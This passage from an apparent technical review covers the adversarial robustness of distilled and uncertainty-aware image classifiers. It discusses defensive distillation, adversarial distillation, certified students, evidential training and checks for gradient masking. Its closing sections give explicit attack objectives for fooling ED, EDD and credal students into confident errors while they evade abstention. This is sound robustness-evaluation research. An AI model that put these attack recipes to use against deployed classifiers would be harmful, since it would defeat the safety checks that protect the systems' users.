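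pₖ = min(max(c, lowerₖ), upperₖ)

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. When at least one class has c strictly inside its interval, raising the upper limit of a class that is stuck below c increases the total uncertainty at a rate of ln(c/upperₖ), and raising the lower limit of a class stuck above c reduces it at a rate of ln(lowerₖ/c). The other limits have no effect for small changes. If the intervals are [0.5, 0.9], [0.05, 0.45] and [0, 0.1], then c is 0.4 and the most uncertain prediction is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Raising the last upper limit from 0.1 to 0.11 adds about 0.013 nats.

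The widths may cause a second kind of masking. The student computes each width with a sigmoid function, whose slope is Δ′(1 − Δ′). On a familiar image where the ensemble members agree, the width might be 0.001, which makes the slope about 0.001 too. An attacker trying to widen the interval would see almost no gradient, even if a slightly larger change to the image would widen it a lot. Attacking the raw outputs, before the sigmoid is applied, avoids this problem.

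## Can distillation or training make the student robust?

Researchers tried distillation as a defence years before anyone attacked an uncertainty-aware student. The first method mostly hid the gradient from the attacker and left the student about as vulnerable as before. Training the student on attacked inputs works better, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs and takes more computation. Most tests measure only whether the attack changes the predicted label.

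### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a teacher at a high softmax temperature, then trained a student of the same architecture on the teacher's predictions at that temperature. After training, they ran the student at temperature 1. In one test, the attacker's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

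The change of temperature explains most of this. Suppose a two-class network trains at temperature 20. To give the correct class a probability of 0.982, it needs a logit gap of 4 after dividing by 20, or 80 before. At temperature 1 the softmax uses the full gap of 80, and the probability of the wrong class drops to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Once the gap exceeds about 17, rounding can make the computed gradient exactly zero, as in the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues re-tested. FGSM and PGD then leave the image unchanged.

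The predicted class is the same at both temperatures, so the decision boundary hasn't moved. An attacker who divides the logits by 20 while computing the perturbation gets a useful gradient back. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the softmax altogether. In its untargeted form, their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max( z_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} z_j(x + δ), −κ )

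where z_y is the correct class's logit, c weighs success against the size of the perturbation, and κ is how far past the boundary the attacker wants to go. The attack succeeded every time, on distilled and ordinary networks alike.

Defensive distillation also makes the student overconfident at test time. Suppose an ambiguous image has a logit gap of 0.5 after division by a temperature of 20, which gives an entropy of 0.66 nats. At temperature 1 the gap is 10 and the entropy is 0.0005 nats, so the student assigns near certainty to an image it can barely classify. Ordinary distillation with a temperature avoids this problem because the teacher was trained at temperature 1 and both models' logits are divided by the same temperature, so the student learns logits of normal size.

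Papernot and McDaniel (2017) revised the method in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, an early method similar to today's uncertainty-aware students. They ran the first network repeatedly with dropout to measure how much its predictions varied on each training image. The student's target then split the probability between the correct class and an extra "outlier" class, which got a larger share when the predictions varied more. The student could therefore classify an attacked image as an outlier instead of assigning it to a wrong class. This defence doesn't rely only on hiding gradients, but an attacker who knows about the outlier class can search for images that keep its logit below that of a wrong class.

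### High temperatures again

Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) return to high-temperature distillation in *E-SMAD*. They train a teacher at temperature 20 and distil it into three students, whose logits they average at test time. Each student uses a different temperature for each class. The true class always gets the lowest, and the other classes get the rest in random order, which is meant to make the students differ.

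The table shows the percentage of attacks on CIFAR-10 that succeeded against the teacher and, on average, against a single student. The last three columns are for different temperature ranges.

| Attack | Teacher | Student, 2–11 | Student, 10–19 | Student, 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.8 | 87.3 | 64.7 | 36.4 |
| BIM | 99.5 | 99.6 | 69.1 | 41.8 |
| PGD | 99.5 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 87.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

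The students look much more robust at high temperatures, but only under the weaker attacks. The attack that works on logits succeeded every time. The basic iterative method (BIM) and PGD had the same budget (0.1), step size and number of steps (ten). They normally differ only in that PGD starts from a random point near the image. That change doubled the success rate at the highest temperatures, which suggests that the gradient at the clean image itself had become nearly useless.

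Two details complicate this reading. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed budget, and Naseem and colleagues don't report how large its perturbations were, so a 100% success rate doesn't prove that small perturbations were enough. The teacher was also trained at temperature 20, yet FGSM fooled it easily, so saturation may not be the full explanation.

All four attacks are standard, and none is adapted to the defence. None divides the logits by the training temperatures before the softmax, and none transfers perturbations from the teacher, which has the same architecture as the students and which PGD defeated almost every time. Until someone tries an adapted attack, the results are weak evidence of robustness. Averaging the students also contributed little. At the highest temperatures, PGD succeeded 88.7% of the time against the ensemble and 87.8% against a single student.

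### Matching the teacher on attacked inputs

Adversarial distillation changes where the student has to agree with its teacher. At each training step, PGD finds a perturbation δ that fools the current student. The student then learns to give the attacked image the prediction that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean one:

L = KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x + δ) )

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared this loss with several alternatives on CIFAR-10. The teacher and student had the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

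| Network | Clean, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | 78.95 | 42.48 |
| Student matched on clean images | 89.89 | 30.72 | 81.32 | 0.52 |
| Student matched on attacked images | 88.64 | 73.62 | 77.08 | 41.64 |
| Student matched on both | 87.88 | 73.32 | 76.47 | 42.38 |

At the standard budget, the student trained only on clean images lost nearly all of its teacher's robustness, although its clean accuracy was higher than the teacher's. This is the clearest available evidence that matching outputs on clean images does not constrain the student's gradients enough to keep it robust. ED, EDD and CED students are usually trained on clean images too, and their teachers are rarely robust.

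Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*. They trained several teachers on different attacks and distilled them into one student using only clean images, and they report that the student became more robust to various attacks. But they tested it on handwritten digits and small clothing images, which are much easier to defend than CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't contradict the 0.52%. Their method also weights each teacher by how closely its logits align with the student's. If closer teachers count for more, this weighting would understate the disagreement among teachers that an uncertainty-aware student is supposed to copy.

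Soft targets also have the benefit of limiting the student's confidence. The derivative of the adversarial distillation loss with respect to each student logit is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's, so it reaches zero when the two are equal. If the teacher predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the target gap between the student's first two logits is ln(0.8/0.15), or about 1.7. Adversarial training on hard labels sets no such limit, because its loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit grows relative to the others.

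A student that met this target exactly would have the teacher's clean entropy, 0.61 nats, with or without an attack. This is useful for catching errors but not for detecting tampering.

### Why a more robust teacher can produce a worse student

The most robust teacher is often not the best choice. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute this to training images that the student's architecture can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and collected the images that all 60 got wrong when each was at its most robust. Of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set, they found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18, 8,979 for a small mobile network, and only 1,559 for a large WideResNet. A large teacher can therefore learn to classify some images robustly that a small student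 can't.

The harm comes from the teacher's predictions on these images. Suppose there are two classes and the student can do no better than 0.5 on an attacked image. If the teacher also predicts 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image does not change the student. If the teacher predicts 0.999, a gradient of about 0.5 remains at every step. The student can reduce it only by memorising accidental details of that image, and an attacker can later exploit the student's sensitivity to those details.

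Lee and Chung prove that an uncertain teacher can make a student robust when the student is a two-layer network that cannot detect one of two robust features. If the teacher is uncertain about images containing only this hidden feature, the student's error under attack on learnable images tends to zero, whereas with a confident teacher it stays near one half or above, as it does in ordinary adversarial training. The model is highly simplified because the student can never learn the hidden feature and the training attacks affect only the part of the image that carries the signal.

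The experiments on real images match the theory. Lee and Chung distilled two robust teachers with five methods. One teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 nats on the unlearnable images, and the other had 1.882 nats.

| Average over five methods (in %) | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Fall in robust accuracy from its peak | 7.23 | 0.53 |

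The choice of teacher made a ten-point difference, more than the choice of distillation method did. The two teachers also differ in size and training, so this table alone can't show that entropy is the cause. Two other results make that explanation more convincing. Across a larger collection of public models, the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness, while the teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with the student's. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a learnable training set with unlearnable images, students of the confident teacher got steadily worse, while students of the uncertain one hardly changed.

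This is mildly encouraging for ensemble distillation. When an ensemble's members disagree, the entropy of their average prediction rises, so an ensemble of robust networks might be a safer teacher than any one of them. This is a guess, because the study used single teachers.

### Certified students

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the label, so it doesn't depend on how good the attacker was. Melis and colleagues combine adversarial distillation with interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, has an output between 0 and 1. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class at the last layer exceeds the highest possible logit of every other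 class, the label is certified.

The ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation ignores that neurons depend on the same pixels and can't all be at their extremes together. Training therefore has to make the network easy to bound. The method, AD-CERT, minimises

L = (1 − a) · KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x + δ) ) + a · L_interval

where L_interval is the cross-entropy computed from the worst-case logits and a sets the balance. After training, a slower and more exact verifier checks each test image.

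On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier certified 35.84% of the student's predictions as correct and robust. AutoAttack left 36.69% correct, a gap of less than one percentage point, which is rare. This robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 53.69% for the student compared with 73.55% for its teacher. At 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was 79.21% and its certified accuracy was 65.08%. Distillation itself contributed little at 8/255, since the best earlier method without a teacher certified 35.41% among networks of the same general type. A specialised architecture reached 40.39%.

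These certificates cover only the label. Bounds on the logits would also bound the confidence, and therefore the entropy, so they are a natural way to certify a student's total uncertainty in a single run. Melis and colleagues don't report such bounds.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, certify an ensemble of five students by randomised smoothing. Each student learns from soft labels made at a different temperature, from 2 to 6, and from images with a different amount of random noise. If the ensemble gives its leading class for a share P of the noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the label is safe within a Euclidean radius of

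R = σ Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a share of 97.7% gives a radius of 0.5. A radius of 1.0 would require 99.997%, which takes a very large number of copies to establish, and every method in the comparison has a certified accuracy of zero there.

At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a single smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 37%, an ensemble without distillation had 46%, and the best version of CEAR had 51%. It is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to the gain from 46% to 51%, because CEAR also changes the voting rule and adds noise when it makes predictions. With σ = 0.5, one version with distillation had 42% at the same radius, slightly below the 44% of the ensemble without it.

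The study's attack results are less reliable than its certificates. Under a maximum-norm budget of 0.03, attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the single network and 46% against CEAR. But the attacker targeted the single network directly, whereas for CEAR it computed each perturbation on one member of the ensemble and then tried it on the others. An attacker who used the gradient of the ensemble's combined prediction, averaged over the random noise, would probably succeed more than 46% of the time.

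### Evidential Adversarial Training

Adversarial training can also target the uncertainty directly, as in Sournac and colleagues' Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT). EV-AT trains an evidential network like that of Sensoy and colleagues without a teacher, so the network isn't a distilled student.

Let αₖ be the Dirichlet parameters, S their sum and ηₖ = log αₖ. The loss on a clean image is

L_clean = log S − log α_y + λ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

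The first two terms reward a high mean probability for the true class y. (The settings listed for the experiments name a close relative of these two terms.) In the last term, α̃ is α without the evidence for the true class, so the penalty grows with evidence for wrong classes. The full loss adds a comparison between the clean image and an attacked copy:

L = L_clean + β · D(η, η_attacked)

where D is a variant of the KL divergence. During training, PGD looks for the perturbation that makes D as large as possible, instead of the one that does most damage to the label.

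Because ηₖ is on a log scale, a fixed change in it multiplies the evidence by a fixed factor. If an attack changes no ηₖ by more than 0.1, then S changes by at most 11%, and no class's mean probability changes by a factor of more than 1.22. A small change in the probabilities also limits the change in entropy, but only loosely. With ten classes, moving 5% of the probability can change the entropy by up to 0.31 nats. There is also no guarantee that an attack on a new image will change each ηₖ by at most 0.1, because the training only reduces the changes that PGD finds on the training images.

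The benchmark tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. Results are in % and are for basic augmentation. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also trains the network to tolerate small changes in its weights. IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF are two recent methods, and TRADES-EMFF also uses Dirichlet outputs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC for errors, attacked | AUGRC, attacked |
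|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 51.63 | 97.49 | 12.32 |
| Adversarial training + AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 96.56 | 11.64 |
| TRADES + AWP | 84.89 | 55.85 | 93.88 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 93.21 | 11.27 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97 | 50.35 | 93.19 | 14.03 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 55.38 | 96.98 | 10.70 |

As with TRADES, higher robust accuracy did not mean better uncertainty ranking. IKL-AT had the highest robust accuracy but nearly the worst AUROC, while plain adversarial training had the best AUROC but nearly the lowest accuracy. EV-AT had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest AUGRC, though two methods were slightly more accurate under attack.

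AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking. At EV-AT's accuracy, a perfect ranking would give an AUGRC of 9.95, so imperfect ranking adds only 0.75. Imperfect ranking adds 1.67 for IKL-AT and 0.62 for plain adversarial training. EV-AT's advantage over IKL-AT therefore comes from better ranking, but its advantage over plain adversarial training comes entirely from higher accuracy.

AutoAttack may also make every method's uncertainty estimates look better than they are. Its standard code returns the original image when all its attacks fail, so the correct predictions in the test probably come mostly from clean, easy images, which are simple to separate from successful attacks. Sournac and colleagues also tested all the methods with 100-step PGD, using entropy as the uncertainty measure. Every method's AUGRC was worse than under AutoAttack, although PGD is the weaker attack on labels. For EV-AT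 with Cutout, another augmentation, it rose from 10.42 to 13.14. The latter score corresponds to an AUROC near 78% if about 60% of predictions stayed correct, as the averages suggest. EV-AT's lead over TRADES with AWP shrank from 0.75 points to 0.27. Part of the change for EV-AT may come from the uncertainty measure, since its clean score also shifted while the other methods' clean scores did not.

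Removing the alignment term D made the method collapse. With AugMix augmentation, clean accuracy fell from 86.88% to 39.25%, and accuracy under attack fell from 56.15% to 0.96%. Evidential networks usually classify about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the remaining parts of the recipe must have trained badly together. EV-AT therefore needs the term, but these drops are larger than the term's contribution to a working network. Removing AWP instead lowered accuracy under attack to 49.97%.

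Using an attack that maximises D during training seems less important. When PGD maximised the ordinary classification loss instead, average accuracy hardly changed (71.26%) and the average AUGRC improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38.

None of the benchmark's test attacks targets the entropy directly. PGD and AutoAttack both try to cause wrong labels, so the results don't measure how far an attacker could raise the entropy of correct predictions or lower that of errors. The training attack searches for changes in the whole Dirichlet, which gives some reason to expect the student to resist entropy attacks, but this hasn't been tested.

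An EDD student would be easy to train in the same way, because its η is its list of logits and one could add D to its loss. This might work better than the robust training Kopetzki and colleagues tried on their EDD student, which barely helped. No published work seems to have tested an EDD student trained with D.

### Teaching a network to be uncertain under attack

EV-AT and adversarial distillation are meant to keep the network's output the same when someone perturbs the image. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) instead trained the network to become uncertain about perturbed images. A Prior Network, such as the PriorNet that Kopetzki and colleagues attacked, is trained to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution for familiar images and a flat one for unfamiliar ones.

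The direction of the KL divergence matters when similar images have different labels. Suppose an ambiguous image belongs to each of two classes half the time, with targets Dir(101, 1) and Dir(1, 101). The forward divergence, from target to network, makes the network cover both targets, and the best single Dirichlet is about Dir(0.21, 0.21). Its concentration is very low, so the network's output for an ambiguous image resembles its output for an unfamiliar one. The reverse divergence averages the parameters and gives Dir(51, 51), which correctly represents confidence that the classes are equally likely. Low concentration can then still signal unfamiliar and attacked images.

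Malinin and Gales used that signal in a generalised form of adversarial training, in which attacked images get a target with low concentration. They then tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and tried to change the label without raising the uncertainty, which is a more demanding test than most in this field. Attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still succeeded, but they took more computation than against standard adversarial training or Monte Carlo dropout. The approach also makes it easy for an attacker to cause false alarms, because the network has learned to be uncertain about images that differ only slightly from clean ones.

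*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats the attacker as a source of random changes instead of a single worst case. For each training image x, it averages the probability of the label over a distribution of attacked versions x′:

p(y | x, θ) = E[ p(y | x′, θ) ]

where θ are the network's weights. The tests used a Bayesian network on handwritten digits with a Euclidean budget of 2. The table gives accuracy (in %), and the last column is for an attack that maximises entropy. All the defended networks in the table trained on clean and attacked images.

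| Training | Clean | One-step PGD | 50-step PGD | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96 | 32 | 6 | 89 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 79 |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96 | 81 | 67 | 93 |
| Mixture of random attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 | 94 |

The adversarially trained network did worse than the undefended one under the entropy attack, but it was already nine points behind on clean images. The attack lowered its score by eight points and the undefended network's by seven, so it wasn't much more vulnerable. The adversarial training was also weak, since it used only one-step attacks, and the network fell to 14% under 50-step PGD.

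Accuracy is a poor measure of an entropy attack, so a second test, which compared selective accuracy, is more informative. The attacker changed the labels of digits and raised their entropy, while lowering the entropy of clothing images the network had never learned. The system then rejected the more uncertain half of the images. The network trained on a mixture of attacks and another trained against a learned attacker had the highest selective accuracy at every attack strength tested. This suggests that training can partly protect uncertainty, at least for small networks on simple images.

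### What robust training costs

Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack before every weight update. A ten-step PGD attack needs ten passes forward and back through the network before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training. In Sournac and colleagues' benchmark, an epoch (one pass through the training set) took 363 seconds with EV-AT and 544 with TRADES with AWP. Training one network with EV-AT for the 200 epochs used takes about 20 hours.

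A robust teacher ensemble multiplies this training time. Training five members at 20 hours each, plus a student against its own attacks, would take about 120 hours, compared with 20 for a single EV-AT network that also outputs a Dirichlet. Once trained, the student and the EV-AT network each run once per image, so distillation from a robust ensemble would have to give noticeably better uncertainty estimates to justify the extra training. No one seems to have compared the two methods' estimates.

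Defences that keep several students also lose the computational saving at test time. Sadig and colleagues report that processing 10,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 33 seconds with a single smoothed network and 162 seconds with the weighted version of CEAR, about five times as long.

The loss of clean accuracy varies with the guarantee. EV-AT classifies 88% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% to 95% for the undefended CIFAR-10 networks that Feng and colleagues trained, although the architectures differ. AD-CERT at the same budget classifies only 54% correctly. For a system that abstains when uncertain, this loss matters even without an attack, because each extra error on clean images either gets through or goes to a human reviewer.

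## What can a robustness test show, and what can it not?

An attack that makes a classifier mislabel an image within the perturbation budget proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have succeeded. If 55 of 100 images are still classified correctly after every attack tried so far, robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 55%. A certificate gives a lower bound, so if it covers 36 of the 100 images, robust accuracy is between 36% and 55%. Few networks have a useful certificate, so most published robustness figures are only upper bounds.

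The number of failures a tester finds is a lower bound on the worst case. If an attack gets 300 wrong predictions past an uncertainty threshold, the worst case is at least 300 such errors.

A certificate holds only for its own norm and radius. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee for a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers every maximum-norm perturbation only up to about 2.3/255, which is much smaller than the usual 8/255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a proof about one set of images proves nothing about any other image. An estimate of robust accuracy on new images has sampling error as well. With 1,000 test images and a robust accuracy of 55%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points.

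Testing on random inputs can't replace testing with an attack. In Carlini and colleagues' example, a system fails on one input in a billion, and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it immediately.

### The guidance on adaptive attacks

Carlini and colleagues wrote what is still the standard guidance for testing robustness. Their central rule is that the tester should assume an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, and design attacks against that particular defence. Running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because their inventors tuned them on older defences. Carlini and colleagues also provide a long checklist, but they warn that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the best defences fail a few.

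They meant to keep the document up to date, but its latest edition seems to date from 18 February 2019. Later papers have extended it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) works through attacks on thirteen defences and explains the reasoning behind each. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) adds automatic tests for attacks that have gone wrong, since researchers can overestimate robustness even when they follow the guidelines.

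Two papers that name the same attack may have run very different tests, because implementations of an attack differ. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 102 attacks, all run with the same limit on computation. For each network, it plots the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each perturbation size. An attack scores 100% if its own curve matches this one. On CIFAR-10, one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

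In 2020, experts held that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can build these attacks on their own, and reports that the task was hard but not impossible for the models of the time. AI agents have improved greatly since, so a defence's designers can probably now use one to produce a first adaptive attack with little effort.

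Progress on defences has been slow. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and say that many evaluations still lack rigour. Researchers still use the 2019 checklist, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it as the reason for testing with AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that try to change the predicted label, so it doesn't adapt to a new kind of output or try to change the entropy.

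### Signs of gradient masking

Several of Carlini and colleagues' checks compare two attacks, one of which should clearly do better than the other. If it does worse, it is probably failing for a technical reason.

| Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Many steps against one step | The many-step attack succeeds more often |
| Large budget against small budget | Success rises with the budget |
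| A budget large enough to erase the image | Accuracy falls to chance or below |
| Gradient attack against queries, random noise or transferred perturbations | The gradient attack succeeds more often, on nearly every image |
| Twice as many steps | Success hardly changes |

The third check needs no knowledge of the defence. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network that failed an even easier version of this check, in which the attacker could replace the whole image. One many-step attack still left accuracy at 16%. The paper attributes this to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss.

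*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defence called SABRE that failed the first check because its accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. Correcting one line of SABRE's code was enough to break the defence.

In *Keep It Real* (2025), the fourth check distinguishes two defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One did well when the attacker used gradients computed directly through the defence, but failed against query attacks and against gradients from a substitute for the compression step. The other lost only a little accuracy under all of these attacks, and the direct gradients were the most effective or close to it, as one would expect from real robustness. At a budget of 16/255, however, the substitute gradients sometimes worked better than the direct ones, so the second defence also showed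 some gradient masking at that budget.

Each check also works for an uncertainty attack. For example, the highest entropy an attacker can reach should rise with the budget and level off as the number of steps grows.

### The Random-Set Neural Network

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR in 2025) reports unusual robustness for a network that learns from class labels without a teacher. Although the network isn't distilled, its output defines a set of probability distributions, as a credal student's does. Its tests show how hard such robustness results can be to interpret.

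For CIFAR-10, the network has 10 outputs for single classes and 20 for larger sets such as {cat, dog}. Each output is a belief between 0 and 1 that the true class is in that set. The belief in {cat, dog} includes the beliefs in {cat} and {dog}, so the network subtracts these to find how much belongs to the pair alone, then splits the remainder equally between the two classes. The result is one probability per class, called the pignistic probability. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and the entropy of the probabilities is used as the uncertainty.

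The table compares this network's accuracy (in %) on CIFAR-10 with that of an ordinary network with the same ResNet50 backbone. Attack budgets are in the maximum norm.

| Budget | Ordinary, FGSM | Random-Set, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | Random-Set, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.08 | 93.53 | 92.08 | 93.53 |
| 0.005 | 41.54 | 63.42 | 23.82 | 60.23 |
| 0.01 | 20.88 | 61.73 | 2.47 | 59.98 |
| 0.03 | 5.81 | 61.53 | 0 | 59.97 |
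| 0.05 | 4.05 | 60.35 | 0 | 59.97 |

The Random-Set network lost about 30 points of accuracy at the smallest attack budget and almost nothing more at larger ones. Under PGD, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.05 changed its accuracy by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. Manchingal and colleagues explain that the network makes many correct predictions with zero loss and zero gradient, so the attack doesn't alter those images.

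That explanation describes gradient masking. If it is right, the 60% is mostly the share of images that the attack left unchanged, and we can't tell from it whether adversarial inputs exist near those images.

The loss makes zero gradients likely. It scores each set as a separate yes-or-no question, and its derivative with respect to a set's raw output is the belief minus the target, where the target is 1 if the set contains the true class and 0 otherwise. The belief comes from a sigmoid function, which can round to exactly 1, as the softmax did in the Bayesian studies. The derivative is then zero for any set that contains the true class. Many programs also clip beliefs away from 0 and 1 before taking logarithms, which can remove the rest of the gradient.

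The loss also has the wrong goal for an attacker. The tests attacked each network through its own training loss, but the Random-Set network's label comes from the pignistic probabilities. If {cat, dog} is the only larger set that contains either class, then

P(cat) − P(dog) = belief in {cat} − belief in {dog}

Belief assigned to the cat-dog pair counts equally toward both classes, so it cancels out when they are compared. When the image shows a cat, lowering that belief raises the loss but leaves cat ahead of dog. The attack can therefore use part of its budget on changes that don't help it.

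PGD was stronger than FGSM on CIFAR-10, as expected, and it cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, so the code worked in general. But the attack took ten steps of 1/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.039, so it couldn't use all of the largest budget. It also started from the clean image, where a zero gradient would keep it from moving at all. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.005, PGD was weaker than FGSM against three of the four networks tested, including the ordinary one. One step used almost 80% of that budget, so PGD had little room to refine the perturbation.

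The 60% is also high for a network without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks in Sournac and colleagues' comparison kept 50% to 56% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Several quick checks would help determine whether the robustness is real or comes from gradient masking. A tester could start by counting how many images the attack changed. Dividing the raw outputs by a constant, as in the re-tests of Bayesian networks, could restore the gradient. The attack should use random starting points and take as its objective the gap between the true class's pignistic probability and the largest other one. The tester should also try Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and perturbations computed on the ordinary network, which shares a backbone with the Random-Set network. If any of these attacks cut accuracy far below 60%, the original result was largely due to masking. If all of them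 failed, that would be good evidence of real robustness.

The published results don't show how uncertainty behaves under attack either. They give the confidence for only two attacked digits, 33% and 48%, and the ordinary network was over 96% confident in a wrong answer on both. The results include no average over the test set, and the attack tables leave out the deep ensemble. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, reprints the tables but adds no stronger attack.

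### Attacking ED and EDD students

ED and EDD students both compute class probabilities from logits, so a tester can use the same three attacks on both. We write zₖ for the logits, y for the true class and K for the number of classes.

- **Label:** maximise max_{j≠y} zⱼ − z_y.
- **Entropy:** to raise it, minimise log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ. To lower it, maximise z_c − max_{j≠c} zⱼ, where c is the class that the student already predicts.
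- **Both:** for each wrong class t in turn, maximise z_t − max_{j≠t} zⱼ.

The label objective avoids the softmax, so it still works when high temperatures in training have saturated the probabilities.

The formula for raising entropy equals the KL divergence from a uniform prediction, apart from a constant. Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − 1/K, which stays large when the student is confident. With two classes and a logit gap of 10, the derivative of the entropy itself is about 1,100 times smaller than this, so rounding errors are more likely to distort it. A tester who wants to keep the label fixed has to reject any step that changes it.

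The third attack is designed to produce a confident error. It first pushes class t into the lead and then keeps widening the lead, which eventually lowers the entropy. With ten classes, a lead of 4.6 over every other class guarantees an entropy below 0.5 nats. The attacker should keep the best image found instead of the last one, since a later step can undo a success.

An attack on an EDD student needs one more term in its objective if the system also rejects inputs with a low concentration. The concentration can change while the class probabilities stay the same, so none of the three objectives controls it. The attacker can add a penalty that applies when log Σₖ exp(zₖ), the logarithm of the concentration, falls below the rejection threshold.

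### Attacking a credal student

An attacker can get a gradient for a CED student's total uncertainty by replacing Wang and colleagues' solver with the solution given earlier. In that solution, each class's probability is a common level c clipped to the class's interval, and c is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

This gives the highest entropy because moving a little probability from a more likely class to a less likely one raises the entropy. At the maximum no such move is possible, so two classes can have different probabilities only if the larger is at its lower limit or the smaller is at its upper limit. Therefore, all classes that are not at a limit have the same probability.

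As c rises from 0 to 1, the sum of the clipped values never falls, and it goes from at most 1 to at least 1, so a tester can find c to within a billionth by halving the range 30 times. The tester should compare the result with the solver's on some clean images before relying on it.

When one class's limit moves, the common level c has to move too, so that the probabilities still sum to one. Code that treats c as a constant gets the gradient wrong, sometimes even in sign. Suppose a lower limit of 0.3 holds a class above a common level of 0.2. Raising that limit reduces the total uncertainty at a rate of ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. With c held constant, the code would compute an increase at a rate of 0.20, and the attack would move the limit the wrong way.

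An attack that aims only to change a credal student's label may leave its uncertainty high enough for the system to abstain. Suppose the attack produces the prediction (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), where the first class is the true one, with β′ = 0.5 and a width of 0.2 for every class. The entropy of this prediction is 0.39 nats. But the intervals are 0–0.15, 0.80–1 and 0–0.15, and the most uncertain prediction within them is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). Its entropy, which is the total uncertainty, is 0.64 nats, so a system that abstains above 0.5 nats would abstain here.

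If the attacker also narrows the second class's interval to a width of 0.05, its lower limit rises to 0.875. The most uncertain prediction is then about (0.06, 0.88, 0.06), with 0.46 nats, and the system accepts the error. The attack on both label and uncertainty therefore has to include the widths:

maximise z_t − max_{j≠t} zⱼ − λ · (total uncertainty)

Here the z values are the raw outputs behind the class probabilities, and λ sets the balance. Several values of λ are worth trying, because a large λ can stop the attack at the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high.

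### Making the comparison fair

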